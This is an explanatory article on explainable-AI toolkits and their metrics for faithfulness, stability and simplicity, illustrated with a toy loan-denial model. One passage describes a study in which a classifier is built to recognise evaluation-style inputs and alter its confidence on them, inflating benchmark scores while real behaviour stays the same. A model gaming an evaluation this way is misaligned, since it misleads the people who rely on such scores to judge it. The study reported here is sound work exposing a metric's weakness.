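# Explainability toolkits for AI models: what their metrics measure, and why explaining a decision does not justify it

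## What explainability toolkits do

An explainability toolkit is a software library that produces explanations of a trained machine learning model's outputs, scores such explanations numerically, or does both. People want these libraries because a modern neural network computes its output using millions of learned numbers, and reading those numbers reveals almost nothing about why the network turned down a loan or flagged a scan. The research field that addresses this problem is called explainable AI (XAI). *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) attributes the field's growth to deep learning, a funding programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, and the demand for explanations in European data protection law.

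### A model and its score

A model, for these purposes, is a function that takes inputs and returns an output. Training determines which output goes with which inputs. Each input is a feature, such as an applicant's income in a lending model, a pixel in an image classifier, or a word in a model that reads text. The model score is the number the model assigns to the output being explained, such as the probability of denying a loan.

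A toy lender makes this concrete. Its model has three features, each of which is either 1 (true of the applicant) or 0 (not true): missed payments, a postcode that the lender has flagged, and low income. The formula is:

Denial score = 0.1 + 0.6 × max(missed payments, flagged postcode) + 0.2 × low income

The lender denies the loan when the score is at least 0.5. Because "max" picks the larger of the two values, an applicant with missed payments, a flagged postcode or both gets 0.6 added to the score. Applicant A has all three features, so A's score is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the lender denies the loan.

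This model is useful as an example because it is small enough to understand without a toolkit, so anyone can check an explanation of A against the formula. A large neural network has no readable formula to check against, so people fall back on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a method produces after training, separately from the model's own computation. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense when it describes its methods for language models as a mechanism separate from the model. The alternative is a directly interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, which people can read as it stands.

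This separation makes a strange explanation hard to interpret. Suppose an image classifier correctly labels a photograph as a bird, but the explanation, a heatmap that colours the pixels by importance, highlights the sky. The classifier may have learned to rely on the sky, or it may have relied on the bird and the explanation method got it wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a person looking at the heatmap cannot tell which happened, and that a reassuring heatmap has the same problem, since a faulty method can make a flawed model look sensible. This problem has led to interest in explanation metrics, which are formulas that score an explanation for a single property.

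### What the explanations look like

Most toolkits centre on feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. The methods differ in how they calculate these numbers.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the input and runs the model on each one to get a score. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution.

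SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's score is the payout. Each feature receives the average amount it adds to the score across all the orders in which the features could be added. A model with 30 features has more than a billion subsets of features to consider, so SHAP software usually estimates the values or takes advantage of the structure of a particular kind of model.

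Gradient methods use the gradient of the score with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the score changes as that feature changes slightly. The simplest method, often called saliency, reports the gradient itself. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature between the two inputs.

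A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, rather than giving a number for each feature. An example is "with no missed payments, the lender would have approved the loan". For applicant A, this statement is false because the flagged postcode alone keeps the score at 0.9.

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) explains that LIME and SHAP need only the ability to query a model many times, whereas gradient methods need access to the model's gradients but not repeated queries. An outsider who can use a model only through a web interface is therefore limited to query-based methods such as LIME and SHAP.

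Attribution methods also need some way to represent a feature's absence. A model that expects three inputs cannot run on two, so the method fills the gap with a substitute value, called the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual candidates: all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred version of an image. It concludes that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions, and that an attribution is meaningful only relative to the choices behind it. In the loan model the choice is easy, because 0 already means "no missed payments" or "no low income". It is much harder for a photograph, because setting a pixel to 0 makes it black, and black can be part of the picture.

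### Two attributions for applicant A

The loan model's score is 0.1 when every feature is at its baseline of 0. A's score is 0.9, which leaves a difference of 0.8 to account for.

The Shapley value calculation starts from the baseline and switches on A's features one at a time, recording how much the score rises at each step. The three features can be switched on in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | Missed payments add | Postcode adds | Low income adds |
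|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, postcode, income | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Missed payments, income, postcode | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Income, missed payments, postcode | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Postcode, missed payments, income | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Postcode, income, missed payments | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Income, postcode, missed payments | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0.2** |

Whichever of missed payments and postcode comes first adds the whole 0.6, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each averages 0.3. Low income adds 0.2 in every order. The three values sum to 0.8, which is the difference between A's score and the baseline score. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness, and Integrated Gradients also has it.

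The second, cruder method removes one of A's features at a time and measures how far the score falls. Without the missed payments, the flagged postcode still makes the maximum 1, so the score stays at 0.9 and missed payments get 0. The postcode gets 0 for the same reason. Without low income, the score falls to 0.7, so low income gets 0.2.

The Shapley method ranks missed payments and postcode joint first, while the removal method gives them no weight. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The Shapley method divides the whole difference between the baseline and A's score among the features, while the removal method measures how A's score would change if a single feature were different. In a counterfactual explanation, getting A's score below 0.5 requires changing both missed payments and postcode, which lowers it to 0.3. Changing low income, the only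 feature the removal method gives any weight, leaves the score at 0.7, and A is still refused the loan.

### Libraries that explain and libraries that score

Some toolkits mainly generate explanations and include only one or two metrics. The best known is probably Captum, which works with models built in PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists version 0.9.0, which piwheels' *captum* dates to 17 April 2026. Captum offers Integrated Gradients, variants of SHAP and many other attribution methods. It can also attribute an output to layers and neurons inside the network, to concepts, or to training examples, and it can search for the minimal input change needed for a counterfactual explanation. The previous version, 0.8.0, added new tools for tracing outputs back to training data and improved the attribution of a language model's output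 to parts of its prompt, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*. Captum has two metrics for scoring explanations, infidelity and sensitivity.

Captum also returns a "convergence delta" with the output of Integrated Gradients, which is the difference between the sum of the attributions and the change in score they should add up to. A newcomer could mistake it for a quality score. A delta near zero means that the software has approximated the integral well, but it is not evidence that the baseline was sensible or that the attribution answers the user's question.

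AI Explainability 360, from IBM, covers more kinds of explanation. It handles tables, text, images and time series. Besides LIME and SHAP, it includes contrastive explanations, typical examples drawn from a dataset, and several ways to train a directly interpretable model. The toolkit's 2020 paper, *AI Explainability 360*, describes ten explanation methods and two metrics. The listing for the current version, PyPI's *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, lists nineteen distinct methods and still two metrics, faithfulness and monotonicity. Safety CLI, which tracks vulnerabilities in software packages, dates that version to 31 July 2023 and lists nothing newer.

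Quantus does the opposite job. A user supplies a model, some inputs and a set of explanations, which may well come from Captum, and Quantus returns scores. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Quantus*, built it because researchers had mostly been judging explanations by eye, and because there is no accepted definition of a correct explanation to test against. They counted 27 metrics in their library, against two each in Captum and AI Explainability 360. The toolkit has grown since then. The README file reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *quantus* describes 37 metrics in six categories:

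- faithfulness: whether the features with large attributions matter most to the model's output
- robustness: whether the explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly
- localisation: whether the attribution falls on the relevant region, such as the object in a photograph
- complexity: how few features the explanation relies on
- randomisation: whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model
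- axiomatic: whether the attribution obeys rules such as completeness

The latest version of Quantus is 0.6.0, dated 21 July 2025, according to the *quantus* page on the download tracker pepy.tech. The README includes a disclaimer that the researchers who invented the metrics have not verified Quantus's versions, which may differ from the originals, and that a metric may not measure what its inventor claims.

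Like Quantus, OpenXAI evaluates explanations, but its main purpose is to rank explanation methods. Agarwal and colleagues provide seven real datasets on subjects such as credit and criminal justice, a generator of synthetic data with known answers, sixteen trained models, six attribution methods, and public leaderboards. They also include an "explainer" that assigns importance at random, to show users how a worthless explanation scores. The first release works only with tabular data.

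Agarwal and colleagues describe eleven metrics in OpenXAI, eight for faithfulness and three for stability, but the conference abstract of *OpenXAI* counts twenty-two. The most likely reason is that the toolkit can also compare each metric's average between two groups of people, such as men and women, to see whether one group gets worse explanations, and that the abstract counts each comparison as a separate metric. Development seems to have slowed. *OpenXAI by AI4LIFE-GROUP*, a page on the repository-monitoring site SourcePulse, lists the version as 0.0.0 and the last code change as a year old.

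### What the metrics cover

At the end of 2022, Le and colleagues searched for every toolkit with at least one metric for explanations. They found 17 toolkits, which contained 86 metrics in total. Twelve of the toolkits were built for evaluation and five for producing explanations. They then sorted the metrics by a published list of twelve criteria for a good explanation.

The coverage was lopsided. Many metrics tested whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether it is stable, and whether it agrees with what people know about the subject. Five of the twelve criteria had no metric in any toolkit:

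- covariate complexity: how complicated the feature interactions in the explanation are
- composition: the format and structure in which the explanation appears
- confidence: whether it includes information about probability
- context: whether it is relevant to the needs of its users
- controllability: how far a user can interact with it

Quantus, the broadest toolkit, covered six criteria, and eight of the toolkits covered only one. This gap exists because a program can alter an input and record the new score automatically, while relevance to a user's needs depends on the user. So someone who picked an explanation method by its scores in 2023 was picking it on the properties that are easy to compute. Le and colleagues compared the toolkits and found that even those scores did not carry over from one to another.

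These counts are as of the end of 2022. Dembinsky and colleagues searched the research literature up to January 2025, not just toolkits, and found 362 publications with relevant metrics. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups based on similarities in how they work.

Newer toolkits have mostly moved towards text. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a library for models that classify text, for example by deciding whether a film review is positive. It has eight attribution methods, including a version of SHAP that also credits features for their joint effects, and nine metrics. Four metrics concern faithfulness, two concern conciseness, and three concern plausibility, which is how convincing or reasonable an explanation seems to people. To score plausibility, EvalxNLP uses datasets in which human annotators have marked the words that justify the right label. A selection of important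 words like this, without numerical scores, is called a rationale. An explanation scores well when it highlights the same words as the annotators.

EvalxNLP can also pass the attributions and their scores to a language model, which describes them in sentences for readers who struggle with tables of numbers. Dhaini and colleagues do not ask the language model why the classifier decided as it did, because it might make up a reason. The toolkit's only user study, with 20 participants, took place before this component existed, so it is not yet known whether the sentences help anyone.

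In EvalxNLP's own trial on film reviews, DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, had the best faithfulness scores overall, Integrated Gradients gave the most concise explanations, and SHAP agreed best with the human annotators. Users therefore have to specify which quality they want before they can identify the best explanation.

Wei and colleagues' toolkit, ICX360, explains models that write text. These models produce a whole passage instead of a single score to attribute, so ICX360 must first turn the text into a number. One method removes part of the prompt and measures how similar the new answer is to the old one. This works even when the model's owner reveals only the text, a case that Wei and colleagues say Captum cannot handle. Another method rewrites parts of the prompt until the answer changes in some chosen respect, much as a counterfactual does for a loan application. ICX360's only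 tool for scoring explanations removes parts of the prompt in order of their supposed importance and records how the output changes.

### Three questions about one denial

All twelve criteria in the survey assess the explanation, not the decision it explains. Even "correctness", as Le and colleagues use the term, means that the explanation is correct about the model. A toolkit can therefore report an excellent score for the explanation of a terrible decision. A case like applicant A's raises three questions that are easy to confuse but have separate answers.

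**Is the explanation true to the model?** Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately represents how the model produced its output. Anyone can check this for A by reading the formula, but a neural network requires indirect tests, and the reliability of the result depends heavily on how good those tests are.

**Does the explanation convince people?** A loan officer might tell A that the reasons were missed payments and low income. That sounds reasonable, and the model would give 0.9 to someone with only those two features. But A could clear every missed payment, reapply, and still score 0.9 because of the postcode, which the officer left out.

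**Is the decision right?** An applicant who has a clean payment record and a decent income but lives in the flagged postcode scores 0.7, and the lender rejects that person too. A faithful explanation would attribute the whole rise above the baseline to the postcode. Whether a lender may treat people this way is a question about lending, and answering it requires a justification, meaning reasons why the decision is correct, permissible or fair.

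## Faithfulness and how toolkits measure it

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with a particular input. Most faithfulness metrics change the input, run the model again and compare the scores, without looking inside the model. If the lender replaced max(missed payments, postcode) with missed payments + postcode − missed payments × postcode, a metric that only switches features on and off would give the same result, because the two expressions are equal whenever both features are 0 or 1.

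These metrics share a basic idea, described in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), that changing a set of features with more total importance should affect the model's output more than changing a set with less. The metrics differ in which features they change, what they replace them with, and how they turn the change in output into a number.

The Shapley method gave applicant A's missed payments, postcode and low income attributions of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the removal method gave them 0, 0 and 0.2. Which method's attribution is better depends on the faithfulness metric used.

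### Removing the rationale, or everything else

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text models that comes with rationales marked by people, proposed two formulas that text toolkits still use:

Comprehensiveness = score for the full input − score with the rationale removed

Sufficiency = score for the full input − score with only the rationale kept

Both formulas track the score of the class that the model originally predicted. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing a rationale that mattered should lower the score. A negative value means that removing the rationale raised the score. For sufficiency, lower is better, because a good rationale should produce nearly the same score on its own. The name is confusing, since a high sufficiency value means that the rationale was not sufficient.

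Here are both metrics for four possible rationales for A's denial, with 0 as the baseline for each feature.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Low income | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Missed payments, low income | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Missed payments, postcode | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |

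Low income is a better rationale than missed payments by comprehensiveness but a worse one by sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a rationale can mean either that the output depends on these features or that these features are enough to support it. Missed payments are enough for a denial, since they alone produce a score of 0.7. But A's score does not depend on them, because the flagged postcode would keep it at 0.9 if they were removed.

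The third rationale, which the loan officer gave A earlier, has a perfect sufficiency score of 0 even though it omits the postcode that would get A's next application rejected. The only hint of the problem is its comprehensiveness score, which is 0.2 but would have been 0.6 if the rationale had named the postcode instead of low income.

Both formulas require a rationale, which *ERASER* builds from an attribution by selecting the words with the largest attributions, as many as the human annotators marked on average in that dataset. Because the result depends on that one cutoff, the benchmark also averages each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

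It also scores random attributions for comparison, and the raw scores mean little without them. On film reviews, LIME averaged 0.187 on comprehensiveness, against 0.058 for random attributions. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the three real methods scored between 0.010 and 0.028, and random attributions scored 0.000. A user who saw only the 0.058 could easily mistake it for a weak but genuine result.

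### Removing features in order

Deletion and insertion curves test a whole ranking of features instead of one cutoff. In the version for images that Sarpong and Commey describe, the deletion curve starts from the full image and removes pixels from most to least important, recording the model's score at each step. The score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from a baseline, such as a blurred copy of the image, and restores pixels in the same order. The score should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

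For A, deleting features in the Shapley order gives scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.55. The removal method's order starts with low income and gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.6. Insertion gives an average of 0.6 for the Shapley order and 0.55 for the removal method's order. The Shapley attribution therefore scores slightly better on both curves. It puts missed payments and the postcode ahead of low income, so the largest drop comes after two deletions instead of three.

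OpenXAI's prediction-gap scores use small changes instead of removal. The toolkit adds a little random noise to some features, holds the others constant, and averages the size of the resulting change in the score:

Prediction gap = average of |score for the original input − score for the noisy input|

The gap on important features (PGI) applies the noise to the k features with the largest attributions, and a higher score is better. The gap on unimportant features (PGU) applies it to the remaining features, and a lower score is better. OpenXAI repeats the calculation for every k and reports the area under the resulting curve.

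PGI resembles comprehensiveness, but the vertical bars mean that a rise in the score counts as much as a fall. The noise also keeps the test close to the real input, so for an applicant earning £30,000, PGI measures how the score would change at £29,500, not at zero. An explanation can do well near the input and badly further away. Noise makes little sense for A's features, since an applicant either lives in a flagged postcode or doesn't. Switching the features off instead, with k set to 1, gives the same four numbers as the first two rows of the table.

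### Checking the size of each attribution

Rationale metrics and deletion curves use only the ranking of the features. Other metrics use the attributions as predictions. If missed payments have an attribution of 0.3, removing that feature should lower the score by 0.3, and removing several features should lower it by the sum of their attributions. The next table compares these predictions with the loan model's actual behaviour.

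| Features removed from A | Actual drop | Drop predicted by Shapley | Drop predicted by the removal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Low income | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Missed payments, postcode | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Missed payments, low income | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Postcode, low income | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Infidelity, one of the two metrics in Captum, is the average squared error of these predictions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as:

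Infidelity = average of (I · φ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

x is the input, s is the model score, φ is the list of attributions, and I is the change subtracted from the input. I · φ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. For A, this is the sum of the attributions of the removed features. Lower values of the metric are better, and 0 is perfect.

The user chooses which changes to average over. If they remove one feature at a time, the removal method has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley has 0.06. If they remove pairs, the removal method has 0.12 and Shapley has 0.06. If they remove all three at once, the removal method has 0.36 and Shapley has 0.

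Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Removing single features makes the removal method the best possible explanation. Choosing subsets with the weights from the Shapley formula makes Shapley values the best, and very small changes to single features favour the plain gradient. If the only change is to remove everything, any attribution with the right total gets a perfect score, including one that blames A's low income for the entire 0.8. Yeh and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because it puts many methods into one framework. But it also means that the choice of changes can determine which method scores best in a comparison.

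A model with many features has too many feature subsets to test, so software tests a random sample. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) object that sampling requires many runs of the model and adds uncertainty to the score, which they consider a particular problem in medicine.

### AI Explainability 360's two metrics

AI Explainability 360's faithfulness metric uses a correlation instead of an error. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), an early paper on the toolkit, gives the procedure:

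1. Replace the most important feature with its base value, which is the toolkit's term for a baseline.
2. Record the model's probability for the class it originally predicted.
3. Restore the feature, then do the same with the next most important one, until every feature has had its turn.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the attributions and the recorded probabilities, and reverse its sign.

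The result ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Step 3 matters because AIX360's documentation page, *Metrics*, describes the procedure as "incrementally removing" the features, which sounds as if each one stays out. The paper states that each feature goes back in before the next comes out.

For A, the three probabilities are 0.9 without missed payments, 0.9 without the postcode and 0.7 without low income. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so the probability drops only when low income, the feature with the smallest attribution, is removed. The metric gives the Shapley attribution −1, the worst possible score. The removal method's values of 0, 0 and 0.2 necessarily match the drops and score +1, because the metric repeats the calculation that produced them.

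The −1 comes from the "or" between missed payments and the postcode. When the metric removes one, the other still supplies the 0.6, so each looks irrelevant on its own. If the lender used 0.3 × missed payments + 0.3 × postcode instead of the maximum, A's score would still be 0.9, but the individual drops would be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and both attributions would get +1. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that most metrics based on changing the input do not account for nonlinear interactions between features, and this "or" is a simple example of one.

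Removing features in groups does not settle which method is more faithful either, because the result depends on the group size. Faithfulness correlation, a metric in Quantus, draws random subsets of a fixed size and correlates the sum of each subset's attributions with the drop in the score when those features are removed. With subsets of two, the drops for A are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The Shapley sums are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a correlation of +1. The removal method's sums are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives −1. Changing the subset size from one to two reverses the result. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents containing text and images, uses this metric with groups of features, so the choice of size still matters.

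Correlations also ignore scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten would not change the score. They can vary widely when there are few features. AIX360's example notebook tests LIME on a classifier that identifies iris flowers from four measurements. The average faithfulness was 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.63, and the notebook concludes that the explanations are "fairly good". With that average and spread, some scores must have been negative, meaning that in those cases larger attributions tended to go with smaller effects.

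The toolkit's second metric, monotonicity, starts with every feature at its base value and adds back those with positive attributions, from least to most important. It returns "True" if the probability keeps rising. For the Shapley attribution of A's denial, the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, which pass if level steps are allowed. But no feature in the loan model lowers the denial score, so any order would pass. The test can detect when an explanation gives a feature the wrong sign, but it can't evaluate the ranking in a model like this.

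Two papers that report "monotonicity" may have measured different things, because several metrics share the name. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) defines it as the fraction of steps at which one feature improves the output more than the feature after it. Quantus has two versions, and *DocXEval* uses a rank correlation between the attributions and how much the output varies when the features change.

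### Inputs unlike the training data

When a metric removes a feature, it creates a new input that may be unlike anything in the model's training data. An applicant without missed payments is ordinary, but a photograph with hundreds of black squares or a film review missing its twenty strongest words is not. In its iris example, AIX360 uses 0 as the base value for every measurement, although no flower has a petal of zero length. Training doesn't ensure that the model behaves sensibly on such off-distribution inputs, so a drop in the score could mean that the missing feature was important or just that the input was strange.

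How strange the altered sentence is also depends on the software. The text-model toolkit ferret can either delete the words or replace them with a mask symbol, according to its source code. The model receives a different sentence in each case, so the same rationale can get two different scores.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this weakness. It gives a text classifier a detector that recognises whether an input is a full text, a rationale alone, or a text with the rationale removed. The classifier behaves normally on full texts and changes its confidence on the others. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness score of one set of explanations from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.2. The explanations were no better, because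 the model had changed only how it treated inputs that no real user would submit.

One way to avoid this problem is to use only real inputs. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines sufficiency as the share of inputs with the property named in the explanation that get the same prediction as the input being explained. If 100 applicants have low income, and the lender denies the 40 who also have missed payments or a flagged postcode and approves the other 60, then "low income" has a sufficiency of 0.4 as an explanation of A's denial. "Missed payments" has a sufficiency of 1, because everyone with missed payments scores at least 0.7 and is denied.

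Quantus calls this metric "Sufficiency". Higher scores are better, whereas lower scores are better for *ERASER*'s sufficiency. The score depends on the lender's applicants, so it can change when the lender moves into a new market. The metric also only works if it is clear whether an explanation applies to another person. This is clear for "missed payments" but not for a list of three attributions.

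Another approach is to replace each missing feature with a realistic value. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* draws this value from the data distribution, given the values of the other features. This is possible because the benchmark generates its own data, so the distribution is known. With real data, someone has to estimate it first.

Developers can also train a model on inputs with missing features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a language model called Steerling-8B to reconstruct text in which random words had been replaced by a mask symbol. The model therefore learns that the mask means missing information, and masking a word during a test gives it a familiar kind of input. This is probably the cleanest solution because it tests the same model that people use, but it doesn't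 help with the many models already in service.

### Retraining the model

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with off-distribution inputs by training a new model on them. Sarpong and Commey describe the steps:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the features of every input in a dataset.
2. Mask the top k% of features in each input.
3. Train a fresh model on the masked data and measure its accuracy on test data.
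4. Do the same with k% of features chosen at random.

If the attribution method found the important features, masking them should reduce accuracy much more than masking random features does, so a larger drop is better. A companion test, KAR ("keep and retrain"), keeps only the top features, and accuracy should then stay high. Both tests train a new model on masked inputs, so a drop in accuracy is no longer a reaction to unfamiliar data.

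Retraining also means that ROAR measures whether a model could do without a feature, when the user wanted to know whether the original model used it. Suppose every past applicant with missed payments lived in a flagged postcode, and nobody else did. A lender's model might use missed payments and ignore the postcode completely, so a faithful explanation would name missed payments. But if ROAR masks missed payments, the new model can learn to use the postcode and be just as accurate, so ROAR would rate missed payments as unimportant. That result may be more useful for studying a dataset, but not for explaining the decision to applicant A, whom the original model turned down.

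ROAR also cannot score a single explanation, because it measures accuracy over a whole dataset. It can only show that a method tends to find informative features. Every value of k requires another round of training, so researchers have mostly used ROAR at small scale. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) lists versions of faithfulness and monotonicity that use retraining to estimate each feature's contribution, but these require the same extra computation and also evaluate retrained models instead of the original.

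### Comparing with a known answer

All of these metrics use the model's behaviour as evidence of what the right explanation is. Researchers who build the model or the data themselves may already know the right explanation and, if so, can compare a toolkit's explanation with it directly.

OpenXAI uses logistic regression models for this purpose. These models multiply each feature by a coefficient, add up the results and convert the total into a probability, so the coefficients show which features the model relies on. The toolkit's simplest comparison is top-k feature agreement, the fraction of the k most important features shared by the explanation and the known answer, where higher is better. If the known top two are income and missed payments, and the explanation's top two are income and postcode, the agreement is 0.5. Stricter versions also require the features to be in the same order,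 to have the same sign, or both. These comparisons don't change the input, so they avoid the problem of off-distribution inputs.

OpenXAI can also generate synthetic data in which known features determine the correct label. Checking explanations against those features is riskier, because an explanation is supposed to describe the model, and a model trained on the data may have learned to use other features. OpenXAI's designers prove that the most accurate possible model will rely on the intended features if the features are independent, the data falls into well-separated clusters, and each cluster has one correct explanation. An ordinary trained model may be less accurate, and an explanation can then score lower for correctly showing that the model relies on the wrong features.

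The loan formula is fully known, but it does not determine a single correct ranking of applicant A's features, because the Shapley ranking and the removal method's ranking both follow from it. A logistic regression avoids this problem because its features add up inside the formula, with no "or" between them. So a method can match the known answers from a logistic regression without having been tested on the interactions that make explanation difficult.

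*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* also describes a comparison with exact Shapley values, which software can calculate when there are few features. This comparison is a good test of a program that estimates Shapley values from a sample, but using it to test faithfulness assumes that Shapley values are the right answer. The removal method's attribution for A would have a correlation of −1 with the exact Shapley values, even though it correctly gives the change in A's score when any one feature is removed.

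## Stability, simplicity and dependence on the model

Besides faithfulness, toolkits measure an explanation's stability, simplicity and dependence on the model, and whether it satisfies certain mathematical axioms. A worthless explanation can get a top score on many of these metrics, so it matters which properties a good explanation must have, which are a matter of preference, and which depend on its purpose.

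### Stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. If an explanation describes how the model behaves around an input, it should still hold for that input's neighbours. People may also use an explanation to predict what the model will do with a slightly different input, and this fails if the explanation changes straight away. They measure stability with a ratio:

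Local Lipschitz estimate = largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for inputs x′ near x

φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the double bars give the size of a difference (the square root of the sum of its squares). Lower is more stable. Captum's sensitivity metric, which Yeh and colleagues call max-sensitivity, leaves out the division:

Max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ for inputs x′ within a distance r of x

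Software can't try every nearby input, so it usually tests a random sample and reports the largest change it finds.

Max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate behave differently when a model has a sharp cut-off. Suppose the lender counts any income below £20,000 as low. Someone earning £19,990 gets a low-income attribution of 0.2, and someone earning £20,010 gets 0. If only income varies, max-sensitivity is 0.2. The Lipschitz estimate divides 0.2 by the £20 gap, which gives 0.01. For two incomes £2 apart across the cut-off, it would be 0.1, and it keeps growing as the gap shrinks. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the attributions do.

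Both metrics penalise these explanations, but the instability comes from the model. An explanation that gave both people 0.1 would be perfectly stable but wrong about both.

An explanation may also need to change when the model score doesn't. If applicant A clears the missed payments, the score stays at 0.9, but the Shapley attribution falls from 0.3 to 0 for missed payments and rises from 0.3 to 0.6 for postcode, while low income stays at 0.2. The overall change in the Shapley attributions has size 0.42. The removal method's attribution for the postcode rises from 0 to 0.6. Both methods are correct to change, because the postcode alone now accounts for the 0.6.

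An explanation that never changes, such as telling every loan applicant "low income", scores a perfect 0 on both stability metrics, max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested this on image classifiers by adding three dummy explanations to a comparison of nine real methods. One dummy, the same blob in the centre of every image, ranked best on max-sensitivity. Another, an edge detector that finds outlines in a picture without using the model, ranked among the best on the local Lipschitz estimate.

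Real methods can be very unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog in a way people could hardly see. The classifier named the same breed, with a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after, but the saliency map looked completely different. Both maps may be correct, because saliency maps show the gradient, which may have differed between the two images. Even so, a saliency map for one photograph is not a reliable guide to how the classifier treats similar photographs.

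Some instability is noise that averaging can remove. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their explanations. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that it cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and improved its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz ratio, equal to the model's steepest gradient divided by twice the standard deviation of the noise. But users choose that standard deviation, and doubling it halves the limit whether or not the explanations become more faithful.

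Stability and faithfulness can also favour different methods. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared explanation methods on 32 datasets. For one group of accurate models, LIME had an average sensitivity (the mean change instead of the largest; lower is more stable) of 0.18, against 1.36 for Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On a faithfulness correlation, where higher is better, LIME scored 0.13 and Kernel SHAP 0.28. Someone choosing by stability would have picked the less faithful method, at least by that measure.

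Whether an explanation should be stable depends on its use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer debugging a model probably wants to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone using the model to learn about its subject, such as why borrowers default, needs influences that hold across similar cases. For that purpose, the researchers think the explanation may need to be more stable than the model.

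### Simplicity

A person can check three reasons for a denial much more easily than three hundred, so toolkits also reward explanations that concentrate on a few features. The usual metrics ignore the signs of the attributions and look at how evenly their sizes are spread. Entropy starts with each feature's share of the total:

Entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

pᵢ is the size of feature i's attribution divided by the sum of all the sizes, and a share of 0 adds nothing. Lower is simpler. Sparseness uses the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality:

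Sparseness = sum of |aᵢ − aⱼ| over all ordered pairs of features / (2 × n × sum of all the sizes)

aᵢ is the size of feature i's attribution and n is the number of features. Higher is simpler, because an explanation that relies on a few features distributes its attribution very unequally.

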